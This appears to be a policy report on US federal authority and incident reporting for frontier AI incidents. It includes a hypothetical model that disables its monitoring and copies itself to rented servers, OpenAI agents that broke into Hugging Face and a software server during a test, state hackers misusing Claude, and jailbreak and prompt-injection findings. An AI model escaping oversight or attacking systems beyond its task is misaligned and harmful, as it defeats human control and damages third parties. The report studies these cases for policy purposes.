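CIRCIA also leaves a gap when a developer's model breaks into another company, because it puts the duty to report on the entity that "experiences" the incident. The victim must report if CIRCIA covers it, but the developer need not unless the incident also harmed its own systems. CISA could then receive a report from a victim that knows only that someone broke in, and none from the developer, which has the model's logs.

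### Regulators of medicines, nuclear plants, electricity and securities

Sector regulators have some of the strongest emergency powers in the federal government, but only over their own industries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to being able to stop the use of an AI product. If it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause death or serious harm, it can order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell medical staff to stop using it. Software can be a medical device, so an order could cover an AI diagnostic tool within days. The order wouldn't normally cover the general-purpose model the tool is built on, because that model's developer does not market it for medical use. For most medicines, the FDA can inspect the factory and warn the public, but it must ask the manufacturer for a recall.

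The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a licensed plant to shut down immediately, before holding a hearing. Plants must notify the commission within an hour of discovering a cyberattack that has harmed safety or security functions. The commission could make plants disconnect a dangerous AI tool, but it would have little authority over the company that built the tool.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory security standards for electricity and can penalize utilities that break them, but this process is slow. The Secretary of Energy can act faster if the President declares a grid security emergency. The Secretary can then order owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time, without notice or a hearing. A large data center might count as a user, so in an extreme case the Secretary could perhaps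 make one disconnect. But the order would have to protect the grid, and the legal trigger for a cyber emergency is a "malicious act", which raises the problem of intent again.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* lists the SEC's disclosure rule among several existing federal requirements to report cyber incidents. The rule requires public companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC can also subpoena records and suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. These powers could put heavy pressure on a developer's management, but they would not help contain a model.

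Export controls and the Defense Production Act might give the executive branch more direct leverage over a developer, but neither creates a general duty to report AI incidents.

### Who leads the federal response?

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, assigns the main federal roles in a major cyber incident in advance. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the pursuit of the attackers. Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads the help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. No single agency commands the whole response. In a significant incident, these agencies form a joint coordination group, as they did after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack in December 2020.

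The Secretary of Homeland Security may also declare a "significant incident" if ordinary resources are likely to fall short, according to PolicyRisk. CISA then coordinates technical help across the government and can draw on a special fund, for which Congress authorized $20 million a year. This power expires in November 2028.

No federal statute makes an equivalent assignment for AI incidents. The 2016 directive applies to them only if they are also cyber incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a similar approach, recommending that AI be added to the government's existing cyber response playbooks. On 2 June 2026, the administration issued an executive order on AI cybersecurity. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026) summarizes a panel discussion of the order. An order on cybersecurity is unlikely to name the agency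 in charge of a biological incident.

An expert interviewed by CyberScoop described establishing a formal federal lead for AI security as a step still to be attempted, and expected it to cause bureaucratic trouble. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force announced in October 2026, might grow into the role, but its announcement alone gave it no legal powers over companies. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could supply technical expertise to whichever agency took charge.

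### Four incidents and their owners

The table shows the position in December 2026, before CIRCIA's rule takes effect. The third column leaves out the state laws' 24-hour emergency rule.

| Incident | Who could act in the first days | Who must tell a federal agency? | Clear owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | FBI: criminal or espionage investigation, warrants. CISA: help with securing the network | No general duty. A public company must disclose a material theft to investors. CIRCIA would probably add a report to CISA | Yes, the FBI |
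| AI-assisted attack on an electric utility | FBI: pursuit of the attackers. CISA: technical help and warnings. Energy Department: emergency orders if the President declares a grid emergency | The utility, under existing electricity rules. The AI developer has no matching duty | Yes, with roles divided in advance |
| Biological weapons assistance | FBI: investigation of the user, seizure of materials. Health agencies: preparation for an outbreak | No general duty on the developer, now or under CIRCIA | The FBI for the suspect, nobody for the model |
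| Model acting outside its developer's control | FBI if there may be a crime. CISA if a victim wants help. A sector regulator if its industry is affected | No general duty on the developer. CIRCIA might apply if the developer's own systems suffer | No |

The arrangements for responding to the utility attack are the most developed, but even there the developer's cooperation is voluntary at first. The developer may be able to see which account was used to plan the attack and what else its user asked about. The FBI can obtain those records with a warrant once it knows they exist. If the attackers used several models, or one running on their own machines, the FBI may take much longer to find out where to look.

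In the biological case, the FBI could arrest the user within hours, but the model could still answer the same questions for everyone else. CAISI might be able to test whether the developer had fixed the problem, but none of the agencies in the table has clear authority to require a fix. The developer would have strong reasons to fix it anyway, including the fear of lawsuits. It is reasonable to expect this of a careful company, but less so of one that disputes whether its model gave any real help.

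Which agencies could act on the fourth incident depends on what the model does next. Once a copy interferes with a hospital, the FBI can investigate an apparent attack and CISA can help the victim. Before that, the copy may be sitting on a server that someone rented and paid for in the ordinary way. At that stage, CISA has no victim to help, no regulator's industry is involved, and the FBI may struggle to identify a crime. Yet this is probably when the copy would be easiest to shut down.

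## What can the Commerce Department's AI testing center do with a report?

An agency trying to understand a model that has escaped its developer's control would probably turn to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The center can read a report, try to reproduce the model's behavior with the developer's cooperation, and advise the agencies that have legal powers. It can't make a developer report an incident, answer questions or fix a model, and no law specifically requires it to act on an AI incident report.

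### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST isn't a regulator, and the institute's job was to study AI safety and test models that companies chose to share.

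On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported his complaint that others had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". The new mission emphasized national security, competition with foreign developers and resistance to foreign regulation. FedScoop judged that the center's main role stayed largely the same because it would still test models for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities.

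According to the Commerce Department, the center's current name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The mission hardly changed this time. The tasks listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reproduced after the 2025 renaming.

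Those tasks include writing voluntary guidelines, signing voluntary agreements with developers, assessing foreign models and running unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks". The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; loss of control isn't listed. The center is also industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research. The list doesn't include receiving or investigating incident reports, although the center helped write federal guidance in October 2026 that deals with incidents.

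Congress has never written these responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026, though a House bill would do so. The Commerce Secretary assigned them, and a later Secretary could take them away. The center relies on NIST's general powers, which include signing cooperative research agreements with companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. These powers let the center work with willing developers but are little help if a developer refuses.

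### Money, staff and leadership

Congress allocated the center $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House (2026). Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

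The White House has supported a bigger budget. FedScoop reported that its science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". The administration then asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $27 million for fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The same request would fund 34 new AI posts at NIST. But in November, a month into that fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported that the center's annual allocation was $10 million.

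The center has also had three leaders in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. During an incident, someone senior has to decide quickly whether to call the FBI or press a company for access, and that's harder for an acting head who also runs the rest of NIST.

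### What the companies have agreed to

NIST has announced testing agreements with five companies. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the center had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson called them "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

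The agreements let the center test models before public release and keep assessing them afterward, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testers need these versions to measure a model's abilities as well as its refusals, because an ordinary model may refuse to help with a cyberattack that it is able to carry out. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

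The agreements support "information-sharing" and voluntary product improvements, but NIST doesn't explain who may see the findings or how soon a developer must hear about them. The announcement doesn't mention incidents. The full agreements don't appear to be public, so one of them could contain a promise to tell the center about serious incidents, and outsiders wouldn't know. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three newest agreements.

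Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2026 set up a separate voluntary arrangement, in which the center has a smaller part. Under the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA design a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, along with other bodies.

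The order doesn't require incident reporting or authorize mandatory licensing. It is unknown whether the framework covers incidents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced it had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

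### What the testing has found

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. Very few of the results for American models are public. In November 2024 the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly known methods of bypassing the model's safeguards worked in most of the center's tests.

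A better example for incident reporting comes from September 2025, when OpenAI announced that the center had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the problems within one business day of receiving the report. The information went from the government to the company, the reverse of an incident report, but the case shows that the center's staff and a developer can deal with a dangerous flaw quickly when both want to.

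The center has published more about Chinese models. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so the center can test them without an agreement. On 30 September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, combined nine public benchmarks with an internal programming test, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

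In June 2026, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports while the government implemented Trump's new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, asking that the center be allowed to publish as much as possible (Budd (2026)). In August, Democratic representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the pause and the leadership changes (Khanna (2026)).

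The pause was partial. In July, the center and the UK institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out a week after news of the pause. So the pause seems to have mainly affected American models, whose developers are the ones that file reports under SB 53. If the center found that several of those models shared a reported flaw, it might not be able to warn the public.

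### The center's part in the March example

Suppose Cal OES forwards the report from the March example, in which a model disabled its monitoring and copied itself to rented servers. The state form doesn't have to name the model, so the center would probably begin by calling the developer to ask which model it was. A cooperative developer could provide the model and its logs. The center's testers could then try to make the model disable its monitoring again, work out what the copies were likely to do next, and tell the FBI what to look for on the servers.

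The center can do very little if the developer declines to help, because it has no subpoena power and no right to inspect a company's systems. An existing testing agreement might make a refusal awkward, but participation is voluntary and the developer may not be one of the five companies. The center could still study a version of the model that is on sale to the public, but that wouldn't help much if the escaped model was unreleased.

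The center could also leave the report unread. It has no duty to review reports, whereas Cal OES must at least review those from developers. Once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, the center might have to pass a report of hacking on to CISA, though the doubt about state-forwarded reports applies to the center as much as to the FBI.

The center also cannot order a remedy. If its tests showed that the developer's repair had failed, it could tell the developer and other agencies, but Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center's staff seem to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but Transformer found that their work had little apparent influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's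 advisers and business leaders.

### Why a developer might still want to call it

The center's main advantage is that its staff understand the technology. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. An investigator without that background could easily mistake a faulty test for a model evading control, or the reverse.

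The center's staff is impressive, but its recent public record is less so. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. This may partly reflect what each institute was allowed to disclose. But the difference in money and staff between the two is also large enough to matter, especially if several incidents happened at once.

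Companies seem to trust the center. Budd's letter calls the experts there "a trusted resource" for leading American developers, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer that has worked with the testers knows whom to call and how they handle a model. The center can also bring in people with security clearances. If the reported event looked like theft by a foreign government, intelligence agency experts could compare it with classified information that Cal OES would probably never see.

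The center can't fine or prosecute anyone, which should make engineers more willing to describe what went wrong. But it belongs to the department that restricted Anthropic's models, and no public rule prevents its staff from passing what they learn to officials who do have enforcement powers. A company's lawyer, if careful, would want a written limit on such sharing before the company's engineers spoke freely.

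The center can offer somewhat better confidentiality, at least on paper. Federal law bars agencies from disclosing confidential commercial information that a company provides under a cooperative research agreement, which gives them a stronger basis for refusing a FOIA request. It's unclear whether the center's agreements qualify, since its spokesperson called those with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. A report forwarded by Cal OES would have a weaker claim to this protection, because it would come from the state rather than the company that signed the agreement.

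### Who directs the center?

A developer deciding whether to share information in confidence with the center would also want to know who controls it, and that became less clear in autumn 2026. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

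ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, said that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP that politics might influence decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

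The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. In a statement, it instead pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of outside advisers. It also promised continued American leadership in AI.

Both news accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they agree on the direction of the change. Neither shows that anyone has altered a test result. The center never had much legal independence, because the Commerce Secretary answers to the president and the White House had already removed Burns in April. An informal arrangement changes how many people stand between the testers and the president's political staff, and whether there's a record of the instructions the testers receive.

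This might encourage a developer in favor with the administration to call the center, since its staff could quickly reach people able to bring in the FBI and CISA. Anthropic might be more reluctant, because a frank account of a failed safeguard could end up with the White House. Transformer reported that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company.

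## How have developers told federal authorities about state-backed misuse?

Developers have told federal authorities about state-backed misuse voluntarily and mostly in private. The best-documented case began in September 2025, when Anthropic found that hackers were using its Claude model to break into other organizations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, shared information with the US government and published an account two months later. It appears to have had no legal duty to share the information or publish the account.

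### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's own report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The first date comes from the December 2025 congressional testimony of Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous model capabilities. His testimony is printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

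| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First confirmed attack activity | No more than two weeks before detection |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 |
| Investigation | The next ten days |
| Account bans | During those ten days, as Anthropic identified each account |
| Notice to affected organizations | During those ten days, "as appropriate" |
| Contact with authorities | During those ten days, with no exact date given |
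| Publication | 13 November 2025 |

The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims. Graham's written testimony describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies, so some of the authorities Anthropic contacted may have been foreign.

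Anthropic wrote in its report that it had "coordinated with authorities" during the investigation and "notified relevant authorities", but it didn't name them. Graham's written testimony is slightly more specific and mentions sharing information about the threat with "the U.S. Government", so at least one federal body heard about the campaign. The FBI and CISA are the most likely recipients given their roles, but it could also have been an intelligence agency or the Commerce Department's testing center, with which Anthropic already had an agreement.

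Graham testified that Anthropic passed technical indicators of the attacks to partners, including other frontier laboratories with which it has threat-sharing agreements. In his prepared testimony, he mentioned no such agreement with a federal agency and asked for "more robust channels" between the laboratories and the government, like those in critical infrastructure sectors.

About seven weeks passed between the end of the investigation and publication. Such a delay can have good reasons, like giving victims time to remove the hackers. But during those weeks, an organization that was neither a known victim nor a partner could not learn from Anthropic what to look for.

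Anthropic's public summary greatly overstated how fast the model sent requests, and the company corrected it on 14 November, a day after publishing it. An agency that receives a private notice has to catch such errors itself, without the thousands of outsiders who can check a public account.

The state reporting laws wouldn't have changed much. SB 53 was not yet in force, and a similar campaign today would probably fall below its threshold, since Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar damage. CIRCIA probably wouldn't require a report from Anthropic even once its rule takes effect, because the hackers didn't breach the company's own systems.

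### What Congress asked

On 26 November 2025, three Republican chairmen wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked him to testify the following month. They commended the company for disclosing the campaign, as CyberScoop noted. They also repeated that Anthropic "coordinated with authorities" but didn't ask which ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Graham appeared at the hearing on 17 December.

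At the hearing, Josh Brecheen, one of the chairmen, asked which division of the Department of Homeland Security he could thank for working with Anthropic. Graham replied that he wasn't an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. His answer is weak evidence that the company had bypassed the department, because he leads a research team and may not have known whom his colleagues contacted. Still, three months after the attack, a chairman on the committee that oversees the department didn't know whether it had been involved. He didn't find out at the hearing, and the record lists no written follow-up questions from him.

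Representative Morgan Luttrell described a similar problem with the security of communications networks. He said the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense were all involved, and "I really can't find anybody who is running point on this." Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, answered that Google works with all three and with others. Another witness, the head of a company that sells protection against quantum codebreaking, singled out Customs and Border Protection for its leadership. They were discussing encryption and infrastructure, not AI misuse, but a developer looking for the right federal contact could easily get equally scattered answers.

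When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks, Graham said the attackers had worked hard to avoid it. None of the questions described here was about how many days Anthropic then took to call a federal agency, which would show how quickly voluntary notice works.

When it announced the hearing requests, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) promoted a bill to create a task force, led by CISA and the FBI, to coordinate the government's work on cyber threats from hackers backed by the Chinese state.

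### Cases involving Google and OpenAI

At the same hearing, Hansen said that government-backed hackers had begun to use malware that calls on AI models during an attack. Until recently, Google had mostly seen them use AI for routine work such as research and troubleshooting. His opening statement describes what Google's threat intelligence team found, but not when the company told the government or which agency it told. Reporting to the government is probably easier for Google than for most developers, because it has defended email and other services against foreign hackers for many years and already deals with several departments.

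Sometimes a government finds the misuse first. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned about malware that used an AI model, and linked the malware to Russian military hackers. Google described it publicly in November. The hackers reached a Chinese open-weight model through a hosting service, so the model's developer had little chance of seeing what they were doing. Anthropic could see the Chinese campaign because the attackers had to use its servers, which Graham called "an enormous strategic advantage". If hackers ran a model on their own machines, its developer would see no activity to report to the FBI.

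In a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of copying the abilities of American models by training on their answers. DeepSeek is a private company, so the alleged copying was not clearly state-backed. A congressional committee can hold hearings and draft laws, but it can't get a search warrant. OpenAI may well have told an agency too, but the memo shows that a company can choose a recipient for political as well as operational reasons.

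On 16 October 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, discussed a different kind of suspected spying with CNBC, involving a recording device hidden in a conference room used by an OpenAI executive. OpenAI discovered the device on or around 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October. The FBI must have learned of the device within about nine days, presumably from OpenAI. The Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October, CBS News reported.

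No involvement by a foreign government has been proven. Prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said the Saudi government had originally paid for his wife and child to fly home, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026) notes that he faces no espionage charge. He was free on bond by 25 November, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

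The OpenAI case involved no misuse of a model, so it is little guide to how a developer would report misuse. It does suggest that a company can notify authorities quickly when it is the victim of a familiar crime. A hidden microphone in an executive's meeting room is clearly a matter for law enforcement, even without an AI incident law. SB 53 wouldn't have required a report, because the device injured nobody and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

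### Why companies tell the government without a duty

Large developers already know people in the government. Graham testified that Anthropic regularly briefs others on its models' growing abilities, and the testing center had been examining Anthropic's models before release. A security team that already talks to federal staff can report an attack by phone, while a newer company might spend its first day finding out whom to call.

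Calling the government also helps a company protect itself. Graham told the committee that foreign governments and other attackers are trying to infiltrate every American frontier laboratory. A laboratory sees only what happens on its own systems, while intelligence agencies may recognize the same hackers from attacks elsewhere. Anthropic based its attribution partly on clues such as the choice of targets and the operators' working hours, including their lunch breaks. An agency with other evidence could test that conclusion and might warn the company about the group's next move, though it is not obliged to.

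Developers also have legal and commercial reasons to report misuse. If a victim later asks why a developer let hackers use its model, the developer will want to show that it acted promptly and told the authorities. Customers and members of Congress are likely to be more forgiving of a developer that reports. The committee's letter praised Anthropic, and Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, thanked it for its report.

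Disclosure can also serve a company's political aims. Graham used the case to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China and for giving the testing center a basis in law, both of which Anthropic already supported. The company therefore had more to gain from publicizing a Chinese espionage campaign than from publicizing, for example, a failure of its own staff, though this doesn't make the report less accurate.

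The most important factor is probably that Anthropic and the FBI both wanted the hackers stopped. Neither had much reason to blame the other. Cooperation would be harder if the attackers worked for an American contractor or a friendly government, because the company might worry about how the agency would react. It would be harder still if [the developer's own model had caused the incident](#), because the company would be reporting its own failure.

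### Legal cover under the 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of volunteering information by letting companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government, even if another law would forbid it. An indicator is information needed to identify or describe a threat to a computer system, such as an address the attackers use or a weakness they exploit. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

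If a company follows the rules, it gets several protections:

- Nobody can sue it for sharing the indicators.
- The public can't obtain them through FOIA or state records laws.
- Sharing them doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.
- Regulators can't use them to bring a case over the company's lawful activities.
- Competitors can exchange them for security purposes without breaking antitrust law.

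The FOIA protection is especially useful, because an incident report that Cal OES forwards to the FBI has no such exemption of its own.

A company that first sends indicators to the government electronically is generally protected against lawsuits only if it uses the Homeland Security channel, which CISA operates. If an Anthropic analyst emailed the indicators to an FBI agent instead, the company could lose that protection, though most of the others would still apply. Once the company has used the CISA channel, it can discuss those indicators with other agencies and stay protected. The law thus gives companies a reason to report to CISA first, even if the FBI is best able to pursue the hackers.

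The law also covers only part of what a developer might want to report. The addresses of servers used in an attack are clearly indicators, but the hackers' full conversations with a model may not be, because much of that text may be unnecessary to describe the threat. If they aren't, the developer would have to find an exception in the Stored Communications Act to share them. The 2015 law wouldn't cover reports about a user who asks for help with a pathogen, or about most propaganda campaigns, because these don't threaten computer systems.

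The law explicitly states that it creates no duty to share information, but it makes sharing safer for companies that choose to do it.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods:

- On 30 September 2025, the law expired as a government shutdown began.
- On 12 November 2025, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026.
- After a second lapse of a few days, Congress revived it in early February 2026 until 30 September.
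- In September 2026, a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

The law is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it is close to expiring. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would briefly extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

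Anthropic's ten-day investigation ended a few days before the law first lapsed, and the company published its report the day after the law was restored. The timing was probably a coincidence. If the hackers had started a month later, Anthropic's lawyers would have had to approve each disclosure without the law's protections. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, so the risk falls on companies that discover an attack during one.

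It is hard to tell how much sharing these lapses have prevented. Industry groups and federal cyber officials have warned that companies would share less (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Those warnings are plausible, though industry groups have an interest in keeping their legal protection. A developer that discovers Chinese hackers on its systems would probably still call the FBI during a lapse, but it might take longer to hand over the technical details because lawyers would first need to check them against privacy and other laws.

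A long renewal has broad support. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that experts also want a long-term renewal, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) noted.

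The main obstacle to a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee and wants a provision on speech included, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which could make a longer renewal easier. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan to replace him as chair.

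### What voluntary notice leaves to the company

Anthropic's handling of the 2025 campaign is a reasonable argument for voluntary reporting. The company shut down the accounts it found, warned victims and shared information with the government in less than the 15 days that SB 53 allows. Its public report was also far more detailed than the short statement the state forms require, so a legal duty might not have produced a better one.

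Anthropic chose the ten-day period, and the public record doesn't show when in that period it contacted a federal agency. If it did so on the first day, agents could have started preserving evidence while the hackers were still active. By the tenth day, some of that evidence may have been gone. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have ruled out a ten-day wait, but Anthropic would have had to write the report before it understood the full campaign.

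The company also chose what to include. Without a standard form, one developer might send a list of server addresses and another a full account of how its safeguards failed. An agency would then struggle to compare attacks across developers.

The choice of recipient matters most when an incident doesn't fall clearly under one agency. A developer could report hacking to CISA but not to the testing center, whose staff might notice that a competitor's model has the same weakness. It could also call a trusted official who has no authority to act. In either case, the company could truthfully say it had notified the authorities.

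Developers can also choose which cases to report. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and Malpedia, an online library of malware research, indexes it under 37 threat-group labels. Some of those groups may be ordinary criminals, and many may not merit a federal investigation. Companies that find state-backed misuse and tell nobody leave no public record, so the known cases probably make voluntary reporting look more reliable than it is.

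## Who was told when a developer's own model caused the incident?

Developers whose own models caused incidents in 2026 generally told the victims first. They told the federal government late or, as far as the public record shows, not at all. Hugging Face reported the July attack on its systems to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations during cybersecurity tests, but it didn't mention notifying any government. In October, it told the White House, the State Department and the Philadelphia police about milder events, about one to two weeks after discovering them. SB 53 probably didn't require a report to Cal OES in any of these cases.

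### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, says that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, which it didn't name, but it didn't know whose model was behind the attack. The FBI is the obvious candidate, though Hugging Face also operates in France.

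OpenAI's side of the story comes mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the breach had affected its data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

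After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the agents' test. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called to warn the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. From this, the two companies worked out that they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

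For at least four days, therefore, law enforcement had a complaint but nobody could say that the attack came from a test running at an American company. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A federal hacking prosecution would be difficult without intent.

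On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability on 6 July, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

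OpenAI's first public account was more favorable to the company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarized it this way: OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face's team stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then made contact. A federal official who read only that version might not have realized that Hugging Face had found the attack first.

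It is unknown whether OpenAI told a federal agency. In describing its initial response, OpenAI lists its contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and two research organizations that reviewed the models' behavior, but doesn't mention a government body. OpenAI may well have contacted one, given its existing relationships in Washington, but it would then have had good reason to say so.

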